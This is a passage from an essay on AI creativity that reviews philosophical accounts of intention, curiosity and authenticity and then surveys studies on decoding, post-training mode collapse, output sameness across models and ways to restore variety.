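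The mathematician Alan Turing discussed her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as an objection to the idea that machines could think. Some took it to mean that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer that from experience. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. For example, he might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, and forget this by the time he saw the result.

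Turing expected critics to reply that the creative act was his own and did the machine no credit. He answered that people need the same mental act to find anything surprising, whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. He also thought his critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

This is a good defence of the claim that machines can surprise us, but this kind of surprise is easy to produce. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. If every sixteen-figure number seems equally likely to you, each reply has a surprisal of about 53 bits, yet hardly anyone would call the program creative.

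The philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that surprise is a poor substitute for what Lovelace wrote about, which was originating things. A rainbow can surprise you although nobody originated it, and a friend's original theorem may not surprise you. Delacroix also distinguishes surprises that merely prove a prediction wrong, like Turing's voltages, from those that change how people understand something. Even the second kind is relevant to Lovelace's claim only if it came partly from somebody's effort to be original. That effort involves interpreting what other people expect, in order to challenge it and still make sense to them.

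Move 37 made Go experts rethink their strategy. Delacroix nevertheless credits the experts with originating something, because they recognised which of their assumptions the move called into question. Turing's answer to his critics applies here too, since people also had to interpret Lee Sedol's move 78 before they could appreciate it. The audience's contribution therefore can't distinguish the two moves. If only Lee's move was original, that must be because of what he was trying to do.

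### Accidents, praise and responsibility

In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this requirement the intentional agency condition: creators must act on goals that they consciously represent and desire. They want to abandon the condition, but they first set out the case for it, beginning with an example from Berys Gaut. Someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The painting is new, valuable and surprising, but the person was lucky rather than creative because, Gaut argues, they did not intend to make it.

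The missing intention could explain the verdict, but so could the fact that the spill was an accident. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard defends an agency condition but points out that a process can be neither accidental nor intentional. Houseplants, for example, grow towards a window neither by accident nor on purpose. A chatbot that writes a sonnet on request doesn't do so by accident either. Gaut's example therefore rules out accidents but doesn't settle whether language models can be creative.

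Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that to call people creative is to praise them, and that praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they do, so nothing that lacks responsibility can be creative. They add that calling a sunset creative would seem to be nonsense. The argument works if "creative" resembles "generous", which we say only of those who can answer for their actions. But people also praise a wine as delicious without holding it responsible for anything. Pearson and colleagues suggest that calling AI creative expresses this weaker kind of approval, which doesn't imply that the system deserves credit.

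Brainard tries to explain what this responsibility consists of. According to the philosopher Gary Watson, an action is attributable to people in this sense if it reveals what they stand for. In 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny and recognisable one. The sonnet praised cheese warmly, but it did not reveal that ChatGPT loved cheese or had a sense of humour. Another philosopher, Susan Wolf, thinks a creator must be able to perceive and appreciate the world as we do. She thinks we should judge El Greco differently if he painted elongated figures because astigmatism kept him from seeing what we see in them.

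These standards are hard for people to meet too. A copywriter who hates cheese could write an ingenious sonnet in praise of it. Brainard could reply that the sonnet still reveals a commitment to doing the job well. That reply is plausible, but it implies that the poem's apparent feelings about cheese are not what makes it creative.

### Curiosity

Brainard contributes the claim that creativity requires curiosity. Suppose two carpenters each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book exactly, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest along the way. Only the second carpenter is creative. Brainard explains this with Gaut's principle that creators cannot know precisely in advance both what they will make and how they will make it. They therefore learn something by creating.

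The argument is that creativity always involves agency and always yields something worth knowing or understanding. It would be odd if these two facts were unrelated, so creators must be using their agency to pursue knowledge or understanding. Wanting knowledge or understanding is curiosity. AI models pursue nothing unless someone tells them to, so on this view they lack curiosity and cannot be creative.

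The carpenters show why probability might not matter to whether something is creative. A visitor could find both dollhouses equally surprising, and would have to know how the carpenters worked to tell which of them had been creative. The example is weaker evidence that creativity requires curiosity, because Brainard also imagines that the carpenter with the plan is bored and wants only to finish the job, so the two carpenters differ in both method and motive. A bored carpenter who improvised a brilliant dollhouse for the money would surely still be creative. Brainard might reply that anyone who improvises must want to find out what works, but a person can want that only as a means to getting paid.

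Brainard limited the claim to models available to the public in the summer of 2023, and part of the argument is now out of date. For instance, GPT-4 had no scratchpad for intermediate steps, but many newer systems write out and revise their reasoning before they answer. These systems still usually start from a goal a person gave them, though. Brainard also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, which is weak evidence either way because training shapes what a model writes about itself.

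### Authenticity and experience

The psychologist Mark Runco, who helped name the standard definition of creativity, now thinks it is too liberal. In a *Review of "The Hard Problems of AI"*, Runco (2025) reasons that if AI can produce original and effective things, the definition must be missing something. He adds authenticity (honest self-expression) and intentionality (mindful choice). He argues that AI has neither, so its output is at best "pseudo-creativity". He compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water but does not swim, and says that watching one would not help you teach a person to swim.

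This reasoning assumes that AI is not creative. Someone who trusts the standard definition could start from the same facts and conclude that AI is creative. Runco also has a practical reason for caring about the process, since psychologists want to explain how people create and teachers want to help them do it. He compares a student who hands in a chatbot's polished work with one who hands in something rougher but thought it through alone. The second student was clearly more creative. But the chatbot wrote the first student's piece, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the chatbot was creative.

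In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), the psychologist and poet Keith Holyoak gives an unusually detailed account of how he wrote a poem. In May 2025 he heard a dying prince in a television drama talk of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Holyoak's house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town. Over the next three and a half months he wrote an 18-line poem, "The Sifter", which also drew on sea grass he saw in Sweden and the first look his newborn son had given him. GPT-5 wrote 18 lines from the prince's words in less than half a minute.

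Two poets who did not know the origins of the poems both correctly identified the model's poem, and one called it "a closed system of platitudes". The comparison involved only two poems, and Holyoak himself wrote the winner, so it is weak evidence of what models can do. But his main argument does not depend on quality. He accepts that a suitably trained model might have written "The Sifter", and holds that the poem still would not have been authentic.

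His reason is that we define some things by what they do and others by where they came from. A shoe is anything that protects a foot in the right way, but a footprint has to come from a foot, so even a perfect imitation is a fake. Holyoak thinks art is partly like a footprint because it expresses a person's experience. Wang and colleagues assumed the opposite when they argued that if two artworks are identical and the human artist's is creative, the AI's must be too. Comparing identical objects can't settle this, since the disagreement is about whether origin matters. For science, Holyoak mostly favors judging a thing by what it does, since people would welcome a cure for cancer whether a human or a machine had found it.

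The story of "The Sifter" also makes intention harder to define. Holyoak needed a rhyme, found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary and came up with "last year's first snowflake", although it never snows where he lives. He meant the poem to express resignation and noticed only afterwards that it ended hopefully. If intention means having the result in mind beforehand, parts of his own poem were not intended. If it means judging what turns up and keeping what works, a program that tests and revises its drafts might have it too. A defender of the condition who wants to exclude the program has to add that the judging must be conscious.

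The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded something like this in 1949. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and "know that it had written it". Turing objected that we cannot check this directly in other people either. He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, for example asking whether "a spring day", which wouldn't scan, would do as well as "a summer's day". Holyoak gave GPT-5 his unpublished poem to interpret and found nothing to dispute in the answer. But he still says that AI has no self to express, so good answers would evidently not persuade him.

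### Neither accidental nor intended

Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the features AI seems to lack may not be necessary for human creativity either. He also responds to Lovelace. If a computer merely follows instructions, the novelty belongs to whoever wrote them, but developers do not write the rules that a neural network uses. Training adjusts the network's connections until it performs well, and the developers may never know what rules result, so they cannot have had its poems in mind.

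In a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, Langland-Hassan compares such a network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When you strum the guitar, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, though the guitar has no intentions. Experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young in a similar way, so his subconscious can produce a song that is neither intended nor a fluke.

Pearson and colleagues think this is nearly right, but object that a single good result could still be luck, or the first of many near-copies. They propose that creativity is an ability. A creative system has produced at least one new and valuable thing, and its internal organisation would let it do so again without relying on pure chance. The person who spilled the paint lacks this ability, as does a monkey that happens to type a good poem. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* took planning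 and many smaller inventions, so we can infer that she could have written another.

On this account, intention is evidence of creativity rather than a requirement for it. If someone says what they are going to make and then makes it, they probably didn't succeed by luck. Repeated success and changing course when something goes wrong are also evidence. Pearson and colleagues say we would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it could tell us nothing about its intentions.

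This view handles accidents well, but it may count too many things as creative. A kaleidoscope repeatedly turns tumbling pieces of glass into new and attractive patterns, and its maker designed it to do that. Pearson and colleagues require a creative system to pursue a goal, which might exclude the kaleidoscope. But they describe a program's goals as its end points and are willing to call evolution creative, so they need a clearer account of what a goal is.

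### What word counts can show

Pearson and colleagues also argue that the intention condition no longer fits the way people talk. They compared how often writers used the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in Google's collection of books from about 2017, and it also increased in a large database of online newspapers and magazines.

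They acknowledge that some of these writers may have been denying that creative AI is possible, or using the phrase "creative AI" without much thought. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as a painter's brushes are creative tools. The news figures are raw counts, so they could rise because the database grew. The book figures are percentages of all two-word phrases, which corrects for the growth of publishing but not for the growing interest in AI. A better measure would be the share of references to AI that describe it as creative. Both series also end in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only late that year.

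Even perfect word counts would show only how people use a word, not whether they use it correctly. Usage still matters here because Paul and Stokes appeal to which statements sound like nonsense. On that point, the philosophers who call AI creative while denying that it has intentions are better evidence than the word counts, because they show that at least some competent speakers see no contradiction.

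It is harder to tell whether most people think creativity requires intention. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial systems lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise together. This could be because people treat agency as a requirement for creativity or because they treat it as a sign of creativity.

### Whether communities decide

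Sarkar doubts that there is one correct answer, because communities of creators and audiences decide what counts as creative and keep revising it. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp signed a urinal and submitted it to an exhibition. The object was ordinary, so whatever made the work creative lay in his choice and in the discussion that followed. Sarkar also cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a modern author writes, without copying, passages identical to parts of *Don Quixote*. The narrator finds the new version much richer because of when its author lived.

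Both examples count against measuring creativity from the object alone. Two identical texts have the same probability under any given language model in the same context, yet Borges's narrator ranks one far above the other. Some communities, however, ignore the author's intentions. Many Harry Potter readers once welcomed J. K. Rowling's statements about her characters and later rejected her authority over the books. Sarkar expects communities to have similar power over how people receive work made with AI.

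In January 2023 several academic publishers refused to let researchers list ChatGPT as an author, partly because nobody can hold it accountable for a paper. This resembles Paul and Stokes's appeal to responsibility, but the publishers were deciding who may sign a paper, and a system could be creative without being fit to sign one. Sarkar may be right that communities settle how the word "creative" is used, but philosophers can still question their reasons and argue about how communities ought to settle it.

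### Consequences for the argument from improbability

If creativity requires intention, and language models have none, they are not creative. The conclusion of the argument from improbability is then true, but its claims about probability are not needed to establish it. Blackwell's complaint that there is no intention behind noise likewise doesn't depend on probability.

The conclusion would also depend on what intentions are. Some philosophers think a system can have them if it pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious, and on their view some AI agents may already qualify. Others think intentions require consciousness. Pearson and colleagues report that Tom McClelland considers this dispute a stalemate.

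The intention might instead come from the person using the model. Pearson and colleagues reject this for large commercial models because neither users nor developers can accurately foresee the output. That is a poor reason, because human creators often cannot foresee their results either. Holyoak did not expect his poem to end hopefully, and John Cage composed with random processes. A better reason to reject it is that many users contribute very little. Someone who types "write a poem" and accepts the first result has done much less than someone who rejects fifty drafts and reworks the next.

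If creativity is an ability, a creative system must be fairly likely to produce good new work, even though each particular work may be very improbable. Suppose a program always writes one of a million good poems, each equally likely. Any particular poem has a probability of one in a million, or a surprisal of about 20 bits, but the program is certain to write a good one. A monkey at a typewriter would be far less likely to produce any of these poems, and it would get no credit if it did.

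Critics who do not require intention still have to show that language models write the most probable text, and that such text cannot be new and surprising to its readers.

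## Whether language models produce the most probable text

The third premise of the argument from improbability, that language models produce the most probable text, is a factual claim that conflates training with decoding. Training a model for likelihood does not require generating the likeliest text from it, and the difference grows with the length of the text.

### The likeliest run of a biased coin

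Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model learns from records of its flips. Likelihood training pushes the model's probability for heads towards 0.6.

The single most probable run of 100 flips is still all heads. Its probability is

0.6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻²³

Any particular run of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable than a run of 100 heads, because each tail has a probability of 0.4, while each head has a probability of 0.6. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ runs with 60 heads and 40 tails, and only one with all heads. Runs with exactly 60 heads come up about 8% of the time, and runs with between 50 and 70 heads come up about 97% of the time.

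A program that samples each flip from the model's probabilities will therefore produce a mix of heads and tails, and almost never the most probable run. One that always picks the more likely side will produce 100 heads every time. Both programs use the same model, but only the second fits premise 3.

Choosing the most probable token at every step does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose a story opens with "The" with probability 0.6 and "A" with probability 0.4. If ten continuations are equally likely after "The" and only one is possible after "A", each story that opens with "The" has a probability of 0.06, while the one that opens with "A" has a probability of 0.4. A program that started with the more probable word would miss the most probable story. There are too many possible texts to check them all, so programs designed to find a very probable one usually use beam search,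 which extends a fixed number of partial texts at once and keeps the most probable at each step.

### What very probable text looks like

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) examined what such searches find, using GPT-2 Large, a base model with about 760 million parameters. In one example, they gave it an opening about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts began a sentence about a published study and then kept repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. With 64 or more partial texts, the most probable continuation it found was to end the text immediately.

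Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. This held for most phrases they tried, including random ones. Human writing does not settle into this pattern. When they plotted the probability the model gave each word, it kept jumping between high and low in human writing, but soon stayed close to 1 in text generated by beam search.

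They also generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and compared their perplexity with that of human text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so a lower figure means more predictable text. Passages made by searching for probable text were much more predictable than human text. Passages made by drawing from the model's full list of probabilities were less predictable than human text and often incoherent. The researchers attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens at the bottom of the list, each of which has a tiny, poorly estimated probability. If those tokens have a combined probability of only 1% at each step, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of including at least one.

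Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the total is set at 0.85, the program drops the third token and draws from the first two. The set is larger when more continuations are reasonable. With the right total, this method matched the perplexity of human text more closely than the other methods tested.

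These results support the critics' view that the most probable text is dull, but that is also why developers avoid it for open-ended writing. The sample OpenAI used to showcase GPT-2, an article about the same unicorns, was produced by choosing randomly among the most likely tokens. Beam search was common for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

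GPT-2 was a base model, but most people now use models that have had post-training. The programs that run these models still draw tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, but post-training has changed those probabilities. Suppose it raised the coin's chance of heads from 60% to 99%. The program would then produce 100 heads in 37% of runs, and most other runs would contain only one or two tails. Premise 3 would be nearly true. Researchers call this narrowing of the output mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value.

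West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base models of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with four post-trained versions of each. The base models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were far more even, although 7 was their most common answer too. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so the bias may well have come from human text, with post-training making it much worse.

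Predictability also hurt the models' results in games. In rock, paper, scissors, West and Potts set each model against a program that could read its probabilities and play the best reply. A perfectly unpredictable player would break even. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and for its post-trained versions the gap was between 21 and 50 points. In hide and seek, a perfectly unpredictable player would have had a net score of about 71. The larger base model scored 51, and the best of its post-trained versions scored 6.

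Post-training did not make every result less random. When the researchers asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four larger post-trained versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model, partly by avoiding repeats, as people do. A truly random list of ten numbers from this range most often contains three repeats, as the base models' lists did, but the post-trained versions' lists most often had none.

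The same split appeared in a small poetry contest. Raters compared four-line poems by the larger base model and two of its post-trained versions on four subjects. A poem by the base model won for originality on all four subjects, and a post-trained version won for pleasantness on all four. When the researchers asked people which poem they preferred, the answers had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four subjects are too few to establish much about poetry, but the correlations suggest that training a model on people's preferences favors pleasantness over originality.

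### How preferences narrow a model's output

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who rate answers for post-training systematically favour familiar text, and that this "typicality bias" is a central cause of mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes the evidence that, even among equally correct answers, raters tend to favour those that a base model assigns a higher likelihood. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would also learn this bias.

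The mathematics of post-training shows how much a mild bias can do. In the usual method, the program raises the reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If it finds the best possible balance, then

new probability of an answer is proportional to p × e^(r/β)

where p is the answer's probability under the starting model, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters think several jokes equally funny but add a small bonus for familiarity, equal to a × ln p. The exponential then turns into p^(a/β), so the new probability is proportional to p^(1 + a/β). This has the same form as a low temperature, except that it sharpens the choice between whole answers instead of single tokens. Three jokes with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up at about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 if a/β were 4.

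The reward objective can narrow a model's output even when the reward has no bias towards the familiar. If two poems start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, a penalty weight (β) of 0.05 makes the first about 55 times as likely as the second, so a slight difference in average opinion almost eliminates a good poem. Skobelev and colleagues cite a proof that concentrated outputs are optimal under common combinations of reward and penalty, so the penalty alone cannot be relied on to keep the starting model's variety. They also note that a single score cannot represent a population whose members want different things.

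Reward models also introduce errors. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. The models gave different scores to answers that people liked about equally, so training on those scores would favour some answers over others that people liked just as much.

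Some causes have little to do with ratings. Chat systems wrap each request in markers that show whose turn it is, and *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) reports that these markers alone made a model's answers more alike, even at high temperatures. Specific training documents can also lead a model to repeat details. Stories by language models often feature a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that two other researchers traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

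### Sameness within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known attempt to measure how alike models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues selected 100 requests from real conversations with chatbots, choosing ones with many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, using nucleus sampling at a temperature of 1. They used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between pairs of answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

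Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both described a line of iPhone cases with the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

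Jiang and colleagues compared the score of 0.8 with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, a length and a vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of the original experiments, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the new baseline. A real effect remained, but it was much smaller than the first comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

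The metaphor about time was also an extreme case, since time produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. When they put it to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so testing whether models overuse it would require asking people for their own metaphors. The researchers tried this with a few online workers but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

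In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 online participants, after excluding 12 others who might have been bots. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In another, they started from a word such as "candle" and wrote a chain of words, each prompted by the one before. The third was the Divergent Association Task, in which they listed unrelated nouns.

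The models matched or beat people on the originality of single responses, but their responses were much more like one another than people's were. To rule out similarity between models from the same company as the cause, Wenger and Kenett based the statistical tests on seven models from seven companies. The creativity tests asked for lists, which reduced the risk of mistaking a shared prose style for shared ideas. Telling the models to be more creative made their responses only slightly more varied. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they all received the same instructions about how to behave, while the people drew on different experiences. But that difference is part of what the study set out to measure. Chatbot users get answers from a few models, and switching to a competitor gives them less variety than asking another person would.

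Poems show the same concentration in single words. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had language models write requests for each combination. They then collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open post-trained models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%.

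The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of the rhymes a model used, compared with 12% in 1,442 published poems by people. This probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs. The human poets were also good enough to be published, so they may not be typical of people who write poems.

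Matthews and Hamilton found a great deal of variety as well as repetition. Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, so they call the models lazy rather than incapable. Most of the rare rhymes would not have appeared in a small sample, which is a reason for caution about studies that conclude from a few poems that a model can write nothing else.

Character names are even easier to count. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. They measured concentration by the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

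collision probability = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. The average was 7.3%, the same as if a model chose evenly from about 14 names. A model typically gave more than a fifth of its characters the same name, usually one of a small group that includes Elara and Elias. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did no better.

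The models' favourite names mostly differed from the names people use most. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the five names the models used most in each language with the five most popular in official registers. They found no overlap in English, Spanish or German. In French, Leo topped both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters and only 0.7% of births. This comparison does not test the models against human fiction, because novelists do not name characters in proportion to births. Still, it is hard to explain Elara as the name the average person would have thought of. A name can be highly probable for a model and quite unusual among people, a distinction missing from the argument from improbability.

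### Asking for more than one answer

If the unused variety is still in the model, a different prompt might bring it out. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and an estimated probability for each. VentureBeat gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." Zhang and colleagues report that in creative writing, the resulting output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as output from a direct request, and no less accurate or safe.

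The added diversity from verbalized sampling may come from listing several answers rather than from stating their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with simply asking a model to list many answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original wording of verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. When a model writes its answers in a list, it can use the earlier answers to avoid repeating them, as the Llama models did when they wrote ten random numbers at once.

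The same idea works well for names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. Picking a set at random according to those probabilities cut collisions by 89%. Their full method also counted the names in earlier stories and rejected any set containing a name already given to at least 2% of characters, which brought the reduction to 95%. The table compares the full method with two simpler ones. The last two columns show the share of characters whose names appear in an official register for the language, as a check that the models were not just making up strange names.

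| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Registered names, English | Registered names, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | 1.6% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| A second model as reviewer | 1.0% | 37.7% | 20.8% |
| Five sets of names and a running count | 0.4% | 43.7% | 41.9% |

Banning the models' favourite names helped, but much of the concentration moved to new names. One model called 44 characters Hemlock after the ban. Merely telling models to avoid clichéd names did not help. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly, and it works only if someone knows in advance what to count. Three readers who compared some of the stories without knowing the method showed no significant preference for or against its stories.

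Ideas are harder to vary than names. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied by most of the study's measures. With the two strongest prompts, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the extra variety may have been in the wording. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar limit for inventions. Certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas remained similar to one another and heavily focused on digital technology.

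### Changing the model

Developers can also change what they reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several methods. One trains the model on answers that are both good and rare, another gives more weight to unique answers, and a third rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods address the cause more directly than a prompt does, but rewarding an answer also makes it more common, which is the creative paradox that Albalak and colleagues described. Bans built into training also make other answers more common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that an open model its developers had trained to avoid a list of overused names stopped using them, then began to overuse others.

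Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, changed six small post-trained models without further training. They gave the models short creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and short non-creative ones, such as "Be precise". They calculated which parameters mattered most for each set and increased those that mattered only for the creative instructions. Scores on the Divergent Association Task rose by up to 14 percentile points on a scale of human performance. Random nouns do well on that task, so the more convincing evidence came from 720 people who rated the models' answers on two other tests.

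For unusual uses of everyday objects, the change raised the average rating for originality by 0.36 standard deviations and for surprise by 0.43, but the ideas became less useful. One was to hollow out a book and fit it with wooden strips to make a giant marimba. Answers on all three tests also became less alike by the researchers' measures. The critics would expect the loss of usefulness, but the improvement in variety is real, and it shows that the models could give less typical answers than their usual output suggested.

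### Whether prediction or later training is to blame

If prediction caused the sameness, training a model to predict human answers more accurately should not remove it. Skobelev and colleagues tested this. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, as the study of names did, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. For the biased coin, two tosses match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two answers from a model that gave heads a probability of 0.9 would match with probability 0.82, for a ratio of about 1.6.

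They proved that the gap between the two matching probabilities satisfies

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL

KL is the average extra surprisal of people's answers under the model, compared with their surprisal under the true probabilities, measured with natural logarithms. In the coin example KL is about 0.31, so the gap can be at most 0.56, and the actual gap is 0.30. Likelihood training reduces KL, and as KL approaches zero, the model's diversity must approach that of the people it learned from.

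The experimental results matched the theorem. Skobelev and colleagues took four post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and asked them to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then trained all four on real people's answers with ordinary next-token prediction. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey.

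They repeated the test with computer programs that people had written to solve set problems. Two of the models began with less variety than people and two with more, and training brought all four closer to the human level. But training on small amounts of data could move a model further from that level. On one survey, the model that had started closest to human variety lost more than half its variety before recovering. Surveys and programming exercises are also very different from novels, and a model that matches human variety may still give poor answers.

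This and the comparison of base and post-trained Llama models are strong evidence that predicting text does not in itself make a model repetitive. Much of the repetition comes from post-training. According to earlier research that Skobelev and colleagues review, some models lose most of their variety when they learn from sample answers, and others when they learn from preferences.

The similarity between different companies' models is harder to explain. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) treats it as a structural result of how developers build models, using shared web data, similar next-token training, and overlapping post-training methods. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models generated, but say the causes remain unclear. A good test would be to compare base models from several companies with one another and with people. If the base models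 were as varied as people and their post-trained versions were not, post-training would be the main cause here too.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, is a poor substitute for fixing the probabilities. When Wenger and Kenett did this, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, which covers the version of their study published in 2026. Training on varied human answers can favour good tokens over bad ones, which a higher temperature cannot do.

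Premise 3 is therefore false of language models in general, but it can be nearly true of a particular post-trained model answering a particular request. Someone who asks such a model for a story and gets one about Elara has probably received something close to its most probable answer. That is a good reason to doubt that the thousandth such story is new, but it does not settle whether the first reader of the first one was right to be surprised, or whether a less probable story would have been better.

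## Whether improbable writing is judged more creative, and how models compare with people

The argument from improbability assumes that creative writing is less probable than other writing. Researchers cannot test this with surprisal alone, so they have to compare the probability of sentences with people's judgments of how creative those sentences are.

### Rare wording in fiction

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers judge fiction by people and by language models. The human writing was 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 32 billion, wrote 25 passages each from summaries of the originals. Three judges read each passage closely and said whether selected phrases made sense on their own, made sense in context and seemed novel. A phrase counted as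 creative if it met all three conditions. The judges made 8,618 judgments in total, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

The researchers measured how rare each phrase was in the trillions of tokens of text used to train the OLMo models. For each word, a program found the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurred in that text, then counted how often the word came next. If "the bottom of the" occurred 1,000 times and "heart" followed it 20 times, "heart" would get a probability of 0.02. The program combined these probabilities into a perplexity for the whole phrase.

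The critics are right that rarity and creativity are linked. Judges were more likely to find rarer phrases creative, and each increase of one standard deviation in rarity multiplied the odds by 1.96. If a phrase of average rarity had a 5% chance of being judged creative, a phrase one standard deviation rarer would have a chance of about 9%.

But rarity was a poor guide to which phrases were creative. Judges rated phrases from the rarest quarter as not creative 91% of the time, and 79% of the distinct phrases in that quarter did not seem creative to any judge. These figures understate how useful rarity is, because the judges called only 7% of all the selected phrases novel. Rarity also missed many creative phrases. A quarter of them had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the least rare quarter.

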